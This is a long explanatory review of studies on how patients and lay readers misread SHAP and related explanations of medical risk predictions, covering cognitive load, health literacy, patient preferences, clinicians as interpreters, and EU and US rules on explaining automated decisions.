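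Most people could name the feature with the largest effect. 72% of the public and 86% of the students got it right for at least three of the four patients. Five members of the public got none right, and the team excluded them from the analysis, leaving 94 in the public group.

The participants then had to choose the best description of a feature's percentage from four options. For SHAP, the correct one described a representative importance relative to the baseline value, based on different combinations of the other features. Among the wrong options were two errors familiar from the smoking example: that the percentage is the feature's portion of the predicted risk, and that it is the change in risk if the feature returns to its baseline value. (The second of these is the correct answer for Occlusion-1.) Rago and colleagues report the results as odds, which convert to these percentages of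 correct answers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 32% (19–43%) | 24% (11–47%) |
| Occlusion-1 | 24% (9–38%) | 39% (28–52%) |

Guessing would give a score of 25%. Only the medical students' score for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than that, and a direct comparison found no evidence that either group understood Occlusion-1 better than SHAP. Rago and colleagues concede that the task may have been too hard to show a difference. The correct SHAP option was wordy, and participants had to choose it on a new page, where they could no longer see the chart and its note, so wrong answers may overstate their confusion. Still, patients are in much the same position when they leave a consultation remembering a number but without the chart to check.

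Occlusion-1 explanations can also be misread. One line of Joyce's text explanation was "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%". The figure is in percentage points, so her predicted risk without that symptom would be about 1.1%. A reader could equally take it to mean that the symptom made her risk about 31% higher than it would otherwise have been, which would put her risk without it at about 24%. The figures also don't add up to her risk. The six effects in the list total about 108 percentage points because the features strengthen each other, as with age and smoking, and Occlusion-1 counts the shared part more than once.

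### Answers the chart doesn't contain

In one trick question about direction, Collaris and colleagues asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The right answer was "You cannot tell", because a SHAP value doesn't show how the prediction would respond to a change. Although participants could choose that answer, 91% said that the price would rise or fall. This question lowers the average score for direction considerably. On the other three direction questions, the score for the bar chart was around 55%, by a rough calculation.

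Collaris and colleagues suspect that people answered from common sense, assuming that a house is worth less if crime goes up. That may well be true, but the chart does not support it, and thinking that it does causes harm when a model contradicts common sense, as in the kidney simulation, where being older lowered the predicted risk.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found the same error with a health example. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom said they knew little or nothing about machine-learning algorithms. The participants read explanations of models that used seven measurements, such as glucose, insulin and body mass index, to classify people as at high or low risk of a chronic disease. One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. The bars weren't SHAP values, but like SHAP's chart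 of average importance, they didn't show whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk.

For each explanation, people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one of them, for example that the model used all seven measurements and that glucose mattered most. For the bar chart, 68% judged this kind of statement correctly. The other statement went beyond the explanation, for example that a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk. The regression results imply that about 20% of people correctly said they couldn't infer this from the bar chart, less than the third expected from random guessing.

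Test-takers may be reluctant to say that a question has no answer. That can't be the whole reason, because the same people chose "cannot infer" more often for other kinds of explanation. One was a counterfactual explanation, a sentence describing changes to a person's measurements that would have led to a different prediction. People found it harder to use than the bar chart, and 53% were right about the statement it gave enough information to judge. But 39% recognised that it didn't give enough information to judge the other statement, a larger share than for the bar chart. Xuan and colleagues found a pattern similar to the bar chart's for a plot of how the prediction changed with two measurements, which 85% read correctly.

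*Explanation Navigator* (2026) tests whether conversational guidance can correct such out-of-scope readings, in a study of 316 people who answered questions about credit applications.

### Feeling that one understands

Participants in the cancer study also rated, from 0 to 10, how well they understood each explanation. Members of the public rated the Occlusion-1 sentences 0.80 points higher than the SHAP charts, and medical students rated them 0.67 points higher. When Occlusion-1 was shown as a chart, its advantage over SHAP was close to zero for the public and not statistically significant for the students. The public rated the Occlusion-1 sentences about a point higher than a chart of the same results, but the students didn't.

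For the public at least, the wording seems to have mattered more than the method. But people can feel good about the sentences without understanding them better. Rago and colleagues tested whether people knew what the Occlusion-1 percentages meant, but they pooled the responses of those who saw the text and those who saw the chart, so the study doesn't show whether readers of the text understood more. They also had no text version of SHAP, because they couldn't see how to make one both readable and faithful to the method.

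The public trusted the sentences 0.46 points more than the SHAP charts. Among the students that difference was small and not significant, but they trusted the Occlusion-1 chart 0.57 points more than the SHAP chart. Both groups gave Occlusion-1 higher ratings for understanding and trust, but there was no clear evidence that they knew better what its numbers meant.

Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for when people think they know how something works, such as a bicycle, but lower their estimate after trying to explain it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion among people using SHAP. They asked 40 people from a university mailing list, in supervised sessions, and 107 online participants with degrees to imagine lending money through a website. A table showed 16 loan requests with the predicted risk that each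 borrower would miss a payment. Red shading marked details that raised the risk, and blue marked those that lowered it. Hovering over a cell showed its SHAP value.

Participants explored the table and rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. They then wrote an explanation of how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results, rating themselves again after each step. The online group had also rated themselves earlier, after seeing the predictions without any explanation.

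Seeing SHAP values raised the online group's average rating of their own understanding from 4.33 to 4.75. But on average they got 2.66 of the eight predictions right, and the supervised group got 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, the online group rated their understanding at 3.64, lower than before they had seen any SHAP values. Over the whole procedure, 72% of the online group and 63% of the supervised group lowered their ratings.

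People could have scored low even if they read the individual numbers correctly. To predict new cases, they had to work out general rules from explanations of single predictions, and SHAP values don't guarantee that this is possible. No comparison group took the test without SHAP values, so it isn't clear how much the values helped. The drop in ratings is the stronger result because it compares ratings from the same people.

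In the study by Xuan and colleagues, some statements couldn't be judged from the importance chart. People who wrongly drew a conclusion about such a statement were more confident in their answer than people who recognised that they couldn't. When the chart did give enough information to judge a statement, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't.

Perceived and actual understanding sometimes match, though. Collaris and colleagues found that people who rated a chart as more informative tended to score better, and the force plot had both low ratings and low scores. Ratings may well be enough to identify a chart that people can't read, but they are much less useful for detecting whether people have drawn a conclusion that a seemingly clear chart doesn't support.

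### Does expertise help?

Professional training doesn't prevent these mistakes. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and six used a tool that draws each feature's effect as a curve. All had a printed tutorial. The researchers had planted faults in the data that the charts could help uncover. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

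Four of the 11 spotted the false ages. Only three noticed that two features held the same information about education, which makes each bar look too small. The team then surveyed 197 data scientists and found that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some were inclined to deploy a model even when its explanations had been manipulated to make no sense, though more experienced people were less so. Kaur and colleagues concluded that the mere existence of a chart and the public availability of the tools had encouraged too much trust.

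There is no clear difference in how well people with technical training read LIME and SHAP charts. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) gave LIME charts to 24 such people and SHAP charts to 22. A model had sorted homes into low, medium and high prices, and participants used three explained examples to work out how each feature affected a new home's classification. Correct answers earned two points and wrong answers lost one. SHAP users averaged 13.73 points and LIME users 11.42, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

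However, the SHAP users did worse when the model was less sure of its classification. Their average score fell from 8.18 points for a clear-cut home to 5.55 for one close to the boundary between two price classes, while the LIME users' scores barely changed. If this holds in medicine, SHAP charts would be hardest to read when the patient is a borderline case, which may be when an explanation is most needed. But the study used only one home of each kind, so other differences between the two homes could have caused the drop.

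SHAP stretches its bars to fill the plot, so a tiny effect in one chart can get a bar as long as a large effect in another. In interviews, several people said that the changing scales had fooled them. LIME users were confused when the ranges for the same feature differed between homes in the same price class. Participants also judged their own performance poorly. Of 20 people asked which home had been harder, 15 picked the clear-cut one, and none of the 15 had answered the questions about the other home correctly.

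In a later task, Jalali and colleagues added explanations of cases the model had got wrong and of similar homes it had put in another class. Both groups then got better at predicting what the model would do, and LIME users finished with the better results. But the questions and test homes were the same as in the previous task, so practice may explain part of the gain.

Differences in skill among non-specialists also had little effect on scores. Collaris and colleagues asked participants about their experience with graphs, their enjoyment of hard thinking and their knowledge of AI. The first two had no substantial or consistent effect. In the combined data from both experiments, people who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but got slightly fewer answers right.

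Education may still matter. Those participants all had degrees, and the questions about graphs and thinking relied on self-reports rather than a test of ability. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, 36% of participants had no bachelor's degree, and people with more education were somewhat better at reading the explanations and recognising their limits. Each additional level of education was associated with about a third of a correct answer more out of eight. Oddly, people who scored higher on a short test of graph reading did slightly worse on statements that the explanations showed to be true or false.

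### From house prices to patients

*Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* notes that research on medical explanations has concentrated on clinicians rather than patients or the public. The studies by Rago and colleagues and by Xuan and colleagues come closest to filling this gap, because they showed health predictions to ordinary people. But the predictions were about strangers, most of them invented, so participants weren't reading their own results.

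Results from house-price charts can still be relevant to health, because readers of both kinds of chart have to rank bars, tell which ones raise the prediction and add them up. Collaris and colleagues expect their results to carry over for this reason, but they also call for the study to be repeated in healthcare. The existing health studies fit the same pattern. Most people could find the most important feature in a cancer explanation, as they could for a house. About four in five drew an unsupported conclusion from a chart about disease risk, compared with nine in ten for a chart about house prices. The questions differed, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but people clearly make this error with health charts too.

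The scores themselves are less likely to apply to patients. A SHAP value for a house is an amount of money, which is easy to understand, whereas many medical charts use log-odds. Participants in the main house-price study were also better educated than most groups of patients. Both differences suggest that patients would score lower, at least on charts with a log-odds axis.

Prior beliefs could make matters worse. In a trial run, Jalali and colleagues found that people relied on what they already thought about a feature such as the crime rate instead of reading the chart, so the team renamed the features F1 to F5. A health tool can't hide the names of its features, and patients have firm ideas about smoking, weight and age. Those ideas will sometimes lead them to a correct answer that the chart doesn't support and sometimes to a wrong one.

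However, patients have a stronger reason to concentrate than someone paid £3 for a 25-minute survey, and some evidence suggests that effort helps. In the loan study by Chromik and colleagues, people in supervised sessions spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the SHAP values, compared with 3.8 minutes for those working alone online. The supervised group's predictions were closer to the model's, but only about a third of them were right.

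## What makes these outputs hard work for a patient?

To read a SHAP chart, a patient has to work out several things in turn and remember each one while working out the next. This uses working memory, which holds the few things a person can keep in mind at once. Psychologists call the demand a task makes on working memory its cognitive load. When a task needs more than working memory can hold, people slow down, lose track or make mistakes.

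Cognitive load theory separates intrinsic load, which comes from the content, from extraneous load, which comes from the presentation. *Cognitive Load Is a Budget, Not an Enemy*, by the usability specialist Nielsen, illustrates the first with the task of comparing 12 retirement funds, which is hard however good the table is. Codes and labels add extraneous load when readers must decipher them before they can start on their question.

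### Six steps to answer one question

Suppose the older smoker from the invented model sees a waterfall plot in log-odds and asks, "How much do my age and my smoking together add to my risk?" Answering takes six steps:

1. Find the baseline, which is at the bottom of the plot with the label E[f(X)] = −2.2.
2. Decode the feature names. Software often uses the column names from the data, so smoking might appear as "smk_cur = 1".
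3. Read the signs. Both bars are red and point right, so both features raise the prediction.
4. Read the unit. The bars show +0.46 and +0.89 in log-odds, not percentage points.
5. Add the bars, which gives 1.35.
6. Convert the result to a risk. The formula is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the log-odds. It turns −2.2 into 10% and −2.2 + 1.35 = −0.85 into 30%, so the answer is 20 percentage points.

Hardly anyone can do the last step in their head. But the coded names and the log-odds are part of the presentation, so they can be changed. If the chart had bars for "smoking: +7 points" and "age: +13 points", the patient would only have to add two numbers. Even with new labels, the patient would still need to understand the content of the explanation, including that the 10% is someone else's risk and that the points are added to it.

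Mental load also depends on the reader and the number of features. A data scientist recognises E[f(X)] at a glance, so it takes up little room in memory, but a patient may see such a chart only once in their life. The aorta calculator uses seven features, so checking its total means adding seven numbers, some of them negative.

### Measuring the effort

Researchers estimate cognitive load from people's ratings of their own effort, how long a task takes, how much people remember afterwards, or physical signals such as eye movements. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) used the first three with charts that explained a model of house prices. Some features had a bar showing how much the price changed for each extra unit, and others had a small graph with a line or curve.

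In a first experiment, 305 online workers each studied one of 27 versions with 4, 8 or 12 features, knowing that the chart would disappear before the questions began. The team fitted a formula to the reading times:

$$\log t = 0.039\,C + 0.071\,L + 0.048\,B + \text{other terms}$$

Here $t$ is the reading time, $B$ the number of bars, $L$ the number of straight-line graphs, and $C$ the number of sections in the curved graphs, with a new section wherever a curve changes direction. If the logarithm is natural, each extra bar added about 5% to reading time, and going from 4 bars to 12 added nearly 50%. The other terms include the reader's age and how accurately they remembered the chart. Even with these, the fitted model accounted for only about a third of the variation in log reading time, so people differed a great deal for reasons unrelated to the chart.

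The main experiment compared three explanations: bars only, curves only, and a mixture with fewer, smoother curves. People read the bars and the mixture faster than the curves, and reproduced them better from memory. Their ratings of mental effort, however, didn't differ reliably between charts and averaged 5.77 out of 7. Abdul and colleagues suggest that all three charts were demanding and that each person, having seen only one, had nothing to compare it with.

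The charts that were quicker to read did not lead to better answers. Participants could see the chart again when they were asked how much the price would change if a feature changed. The bars-only group made the largest errors and the curves-only group the smallest. One participant with the mixed chart complained that the bars left much of the maths to the reader, and another found it confusing that an "increase" in a negative bar meant a bigger fall. Although the bars took less effort to read, they took more effort to use. SHAP bars would be worse for such questions because they don't contain the answer.

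### Longer and shorter explanations

Other experiments have varied the length of explanations. Abdul and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Narayanan and colleagues, in which people took longer to understand explanations made of more chunks of text. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with 1,250 lay users, who estimated a model's output better when it used two features instead of eight and they could see the weight of each. That model was linear, so estimating its output took only simple arithmetic. The result may not hold for more complicated models.

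*Incremental XAI* (2024) warns that showing fewer features limits what an explanation can express, and that oversimplified explanations erode trust. If a SHAP chart drops its smaller bars without merging them into one, the remaining bars no longer add up to the prediction. However, *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) cites research suggesting that too much technical information overloads patients, who then leave the decision to the doctor.

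### When less effort comes with better answers

*Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) found that medical students did best with the explanations they rated as least effortful. The analysis covered 246 students, who decided whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19. Each student judged one image without an explanation and five with different kinds of explanation, rating their mental effort from 1 to 7 each time.

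| Explanation | Median effort | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
| How the model works overall | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
| What change would alter the result | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds |
| Similar cases | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| Why the model did not give the other result | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds |
| Which parts of the image mattered | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |

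Herm classes SHAP and LIME with the last kind of explanation, which did best. But the students saw a grey area outlined on an X-ray, with no feature names, signs or units. Herm deliberately left out SHAP's own graphics and colours, and cites earlier work in which confusing colours and additional information led people to misread SHAP. Overreliance may also partly explain the good scores. The model was right about 96% of the time in testing, so students who followed it would usually have been right without much thought. Herm saw possible signs of this and recommends testing whether people notice when the model is wrong.

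Two newer studies also relied on ratings. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, in a task unrelated to medicine. Explanations lowered ratings of mental demand regardless of their format. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which concerns breast cancer care, more explanation generally lowered mental demand, but one version raised it because it introduced a different kind of information.

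These people had a task that the explanation helped them do. A patient who has just heard "your risk is 26%" has no X-ray to classify, so the chart is extra work. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) similarly predicted that SHAP would save effort for people checking alerts when a case has many features, but could increase it when there are only a few, because they would have more to read than a single score.

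Physical measurements could help where ratings fail. *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload through Interactive Process* (2019) looked for signs of workload in the brain while people used a system that gave explanations. Herm recommends eye tracking and brain recordings for future studies.

### Numeracy, graph literacy and health literacy

The same chart is harder for some people than for others, partly because people differ in three skills. Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including percentages and probabilities. Graph literacy is the ability to get information from charts. Health literacy is the ability to find, understand, judge and apply health information (Schaeffer, Griese and colleagues, 2025, *Health Literacy in Times of Societal Uncertainty*). Reading the aorta calculator's SHAP chart takes all three, because a user has to know what HDL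 cholesterol is, see which way its bar points and understand what a change in probability means.

Before their main experiment, Abdul and colleagues tested participants' graph literacy, requiring a score of at least 80% on questions about line and bar charts. Only 398 of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey (21%) passed. They concluded that most lay users are not well enough equipped to interpret such explanations. Online workers may hurry through a test, so 21% isn't an estimate for the whole population. The screening also means that the study's results on reading time and memory come from unusually good chart readers. Ankolekar notes that many highly educated people also struggle with medical statistics.

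Ankolekar writes that 22% to 58% of EU citizens have difficulty with the information they need to navigate health services. The figure comes from a policy brief, Health Action International's *Digital Health Literacy* (2024), which links to a summary of a large survey, *Executive Summary of the International Report on the Methodology, Results, and Recommendations* (Pelikan, Straßmayr and colleagues, 2022). In that summary, the percentages are shares of answers rather than of people. Respondents in 13 countries rated how easy they found eight tasks involving digital health information, such as judging whether it was reliable. On average, 38% of the answers were "difficult" or "very difficult", ranging from 22% in one country to 58% in another.

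An average of 38% could mean that everyone finds three of the eight tasks hard, or that 38% of people find all eight hard and the rest find none hard. The range therefore can't show how many citizens have difficulty. The 13 countries it covers include Israel, Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU. The range also excludes navigating health services, which the survey measured separately. People found that harder, with 45% of answers in the two "difficult" categories.

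The same survey found that between 25% and 72% of residents, depending on the country, had limited general health literacy in 2019–2021. Schaeffer and colleagues interviewed 2,648 adults in Germany between October 2024 and January 2025 and found low health literacy in 55.7%, down from 58.8% five years earlier. The share was 62.8% among people aged 65 and over, 61.6% among people with several chronic conditions and 71.1% among those with little education. M-POHL, the World Health Organization network behind these surveys, is running a new international round from 2024 to 2026 that includes the German study.

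All these figures come from people's own ratings of how hard they find things. Someone who confidently misreads a chart would rate the task as easy, so the surveys can't show how many people would misread a waterfall plot.

### Reading a chart after a stroke

Patients may receive a prediction when illness has made it hard to concentrate. Allaart, van Houwelingen and colleagues (2025), in *The Significance of a Cerebrovascular Accident Outcome Prediction Model for Patients*, held focus groups at a Dutch hospital with nine people who had had a stroke and four relatives or other carers. They showed participants mock-ups of a model that predicts how well a patient will function after three months and how long they will stay in a rehabilitation centre. One version used red and green bars to show each feature's contribution to the prediction. A simpler version only named the most important features.

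Several patients and carers found the display hard to understand, and they still struggled after a second explanation. Medical terms remained a problem even after someone had explained them. One patient said his stroke had left him unable to concentrate enough to read. Another participant thought the display might be convenient for a doctor but was too hard for a patient. Most people understood the charts after looking at them a little longer, but they agreed that patients would need an explanation from someone with medical training or a simple text alongside.

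Most participants preferred the version with more graphics, so switching to plain text would not obviously help. One said graphs were easier for people who have trouble reading or concentrating. A few disliked the bars, which they felt showed too much information about things a patient couldn't change.

Doctors and nurses in separate groups found the display quite clear, and most expected patients to understand it once someone had explained it. But they also said patients always claim to understand, even when they don't.

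Some patients also said they had not understood or could not remember the information they received when they left hospital. Most blamed getting so much information so soon after the stroke, and the emotions of their stay. One woman had aphasia, a loss of language caused by the stroke, and hadn't known what to ask. Some patients feared that a bad prediction would frighten them or reduce their motivation for rehabilitation, but most patients didn't want doctors to hide bad results.

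These accounts suggest that anxiety and exhaustion could add to the effort of reading a chart, but Allaart and colleagues didn't test comprehension or measure either effect. The focus groups took place months after the strokes and included nobody with a very severe stroke or trouble reading, so patients at discharge might find the display even harder. However, the mock-ups described fictional patients, which the team thinks made them harder to follow than a person's own prediction would have been.

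The experiments on cognitive load don't establish how hard these outputs are for patients, because Abdul and colleagues tested online workers and Herm tested medical students. Neither set out to recruit people who were ill, and no participant was reading a prediction about their own future. The German survey found that low health literacy was more common among people with several chronic conditions, but they also tend to be older, so illness may not be the cause.

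Allaart and colleagues decided to aim their display at professionals. They kept the bars but removed the explanations of abbreviations that professionals know, such as NIHSS, a scale of stroke severity. Any patient who sees the new version therefore has more to decode.

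## What do patients want explained, and what does the law require?

Patients want to know which facts about them led to a prediction. They also want to know how often the model is right, what they should do about the result and who can explain it to them, none of which a SHAP chart shows. European law gives some people a right to an explanation, but that right probably doesn't cover most medical predictions. US law gives patients access to predictions in their records but doesn't require anyone to explain them.

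### Interviews about a depression score

Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, interviewed 18 patients who were pregnant or had given birth in the past year, 8 health professionals, and a group of AI developers (8 according to the abstract, 10 according to the table of participants). The interviews were about a model that uses medical records to predict depression after childbirth. Patients and professionals saw a mock-up for an invented patient called Cynthia, who was 35 weeks pregnant. The mock-up marked her risk on a number line and recommended action above 30%.

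Patients struggled to understand what the percentage meant and why 30% mattered. One assumed that treatment would start at 75% or 80% and asked, "what about those people in the middle?" The same patient imagined scoring 100, thinking "oh i passed", and then wondering why the doctor wanted to talk and why child protection services had come. Someone who mistakes a high risk score for a good mark will misread the bars in a SHAP chart, even if the chart is clearly designed.

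The chart also couldn't show why the threshold was 30%. The model's developers chose that figure because it gave the best balance between correct warnings and false alarms. SHAP can explain how the model reached 32%, for example, but the decision to act above 30% comes afterwards and isn't part of the model. Professionals had trouble with this too. One said that a nurse who saw 32% wouldn't know whether to call the obstetrician, the social worker or psychiatry.

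Patients generally wanted to see all the features, whereas a few participants in the stroke study by Allaart and colleagues wanted to see only the ones they could change. Patients also needed better labels than medical-record terms such as "thyroid preparations" or "hyperemesis" (severe vomiting in pregnancy). Health professionals suggested showing what lowered the risk as well as what raised it. Benda and colleagues add that sensitive features, such as marital status or body mass index, need careful handling.

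Patients' wish to see everything conflicts with the evidence on mental effort. An early version of the depression model used 32 features, and a chart with 32 bars would be slow to read even with plain-language labels. A designer could show a few features first and let patients open the rest, but the interviews didn't test that.

Patients also disagreed about when and how they should see a prediction. Some wanted it in their online records before an appointment so they had time to think, while others wanted someone to explain it to them in person. Ideally, patients wanted to know how accurate the model was for them personally. One patient assumed that anything in the patient portal was accurate, which is a good reason not to put an unexplained prediction there.

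Eighteen interviews can't show how common any of these views are, and some of the fears, such as losing a child to the authorities, are specific to this condition.

### What larger surveys add

*Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* (Benda, Desai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 500 US adults in 2022. The sample matched the population in age, race and gender, and 43% had been told at some time that they had a mental illness. Asked about an AI program that supported treatment for depression, 402 of the 500 said it was "very important" to understand which individual factors drove their risk.

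Accuracy didn't fully make up for a missing explanation. Most respondents (77%) said they would be uncomfortable receiving a mental health diagnosis from a program that was right 90% of the time but couldn't explain why it made the diagnosis. At 98% accuracy, 58% still said they would be uncomfortable.

People seem much less concerned about explanations when nobody asks about them specifically. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) asked 1,185 US adults in 2024 what worried them about AI in medical decisions. Only 21 of 1,172 responses (1.8%) were mainly about transparency, compared with 100 about errors and 103 about trust in general. The researchers gave each response a single code, so they may have missed some people who mentioned transparency in passing. Even so, the low count suggests that people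 give explanations high ratings partly because it is easy to agree that they matter.

The main part of the survey presented six medical situations, including possible lung cancer, depression and a vaccination. The recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator or a doctor with AI. Compared with the calculator, the odds that people trusted rather than distrusted the recommendation were 41% lower with AI and 35% higher with the doctor alone. The odds of being likely rather than unlikely to follow it were 16% lower with AI than with a calculator. When people chose which of the three they preferred, 46% to 54% picked the doctor with a calculator in every situation except depression, where the doctor alone was narrowly ahead. Between 18% and 21% picked the doctor with AI.

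Rossi and colleagues told participants beforehand that risk calculators use simple maths and can easily explain their results, while AI "cannot always explain the rules it used". They acknowledge that these definitions probably influenced the answers. We therefore can't tell from the results whether people prefer calculators because calculators are explainable or because people dislike the word "AI". The two categories also overlap in practice, since the aorta calculator looks like a risk calculator to its users but runs on a machine-learning model.

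A third approach is to make people choose between kinds of information. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) showed 340 US patients 16 pairs of labels each for an imaginary smartwatch system that detects an irregular heartbeat. The labels varied in eight kinds of information. Four of these made patients more likely to trust the device (by 14.1% to 19.3%) and to accept it (by 13.3% to 17.9%): regulatory approval, high performance, oversight by a health professional and the benefit that AI added to usual care. In a second experiment, where patients rated labels one at a time, information about data privacy and safety procedures had less influence.

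None of the eight explained a patient's own result, so the experiment can't show how such explanations compare with the rest. It does show that patients respond to information a SHAP chart leaves out, such as how well the model performs or whether a doctor checks it. But the experiment measured trust and acceptance, and an explanation can persuade patients who don't understand it.

### The clinician as interpreter

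A translation layer is anything placed between raw SHAP or LIME output and readers to help them understand it. Most patients in the depression interviews wanted that layer to be a person. One said staff should see patients in the office and "explain the chart carefully". In the mental health survey, only 25% of respondents were comfortable with AI telling someone they had clinical depression, and only 21% with it telling someone they had bipolar disorder.

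A good clinician can explain much of what the chart leaves out. A doctor who saw the misleading bar for insulin in Carriero and colleagues' kidney simulation would tell the patient to keep taking it. A doctor can also help the patient use a prediction to make a choice, by explaining what a referral involves or whether a 32% risk needs action this week.

However, most of the health professionals interviewed by Benda and colleagues didn't feel qualified for this job. They also worried about time, and one asked, "how much time are you spending to explain it?" The study recommends giving professionals training and protected time. Spending five minutes on an explanation for each of 12 patients would take an hour of the day's clinic time, which hospitals can rarely spare.

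Clinicians need training because they may not understand the output themselves. Ankolekar describes a radiologist who receives an 87% probability that a lung nodule is cancer, along with a heat map of the scan. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist realises that the output doesn't show why. Clinicians may also misread SHAP, even though it names reasons for a prediction. In the cancer study by Rago and colleagues, medical students did no better than guessing when asked what a SHAP percentage meant. A doctor with the same misunderstanding could tell the older smoker that quitting would lower the risk by 7 points, and the patient would have more reason to believe this from a doctor than from their own misreading of the chart.

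Clinicians may also defer to the model. Ankolekar cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience more likely to misread mammograms. A clinician who has deferred may simply repeat the model's conclusion to a patient, who is more likely to trust it coming from a clinician. Yet patients expect the clinician to take responsibility for the result. In the survey by Benda and colleagues, 82% held the mental health professional responsible for an error made while using a computer program, and 6% blamed the company that made the program.

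### The EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a right to an explanation. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation has made a decision about someone based on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

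The right in Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those used to decide who is eligible for public healthcare, price health insurance and sort emergency patients by urgency. Medical devices come under Annex I, which covers products regulated by EU safety law, and a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device falls outside Article 86. Ankolekar writes that many medical systems will count as high-risk because they are regulated as devices, so the Act may not cover them all, even though Ankolekar also writes that it gives patients a legal basis to seek explanations of medical recommendations. A person who tries an online calculator at home has no right to an explanation either, because no organisation has made a decision about them.

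A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the right would begin. A later amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept that date but postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it before the classification rules apply.

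Even after that, the amendment exempts systems put on the market before the new rules apply, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

A SHAP chart alone would probably not satisfy Article 86. Suppose an emergency department uses a model to decide who waits. The chart could show that age and blood pressure raised a patient's score. But the patient also has a right to know what part the score played in the decision, such as whether a nurse could override it, and what else counted. The chart can't show this because it depends on the hospital's procedures, and SHAP explains only the model's output.

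### Data protection law and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data, where the organisation generally needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in Recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble, and *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes a long academic dispute over whether the right exists.

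Article 15 provides a firmer basis, entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions, and about their significance and likely consequences. Article 12 requires this information to be concise, intelligible and easy to access.

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice clarified what the GDPR requires companies to explain about automated decisions, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit too poor. The court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Trade secrets don't automatically justify withholding an explanation. If the company claims them, it must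 give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For the older smoker, that might be "if you were a non-smoker, the model would predict 20% instead of 30%". The SHAP value of 7 doesn't provide the 20% figure. A list of SHAP values in plain words might still count as meaningful information about the logic, particularly if it included the baseline. A waterfall plot in log-odds would be less likely to count as intelligible.

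These rights apply in medicine only if a decision is solely automated, and a clinician usually makes the final decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, since the human oversight that protects patients may also weaken their claim to an explanation. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated the calculation of a credit score as an automated decision in its own right when another company "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might extend these rights to patients whose hospital nearly always follows an outside supplier's risk score, but the ruling was about credit, and courts could treat medical judgement differently.

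Article 86 was partly meant to fill this gap, because it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and an article from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

### Access without explanation in the United States

US law focuses on access to records. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 forbids health organisations from blocking patients' access to their electronic health information. Benda and colleagues point out that patients may therefore see an AI risk prediction before anyone has discussed it with them. The older privacy law, HIPAA, also gives patients a right to records used to make decisions about them. But under government guidance, providers needn't create explanatory material that doesn't already exist.

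If a SHAP chart is part of those records, a hospital can usually meet its duty by releasing the chart with E[f(X)] and the coded feature names still in it, even if the patient can't understand it. If the record contains only the percentage, the law generally doesn't require the hospital to make a chart.

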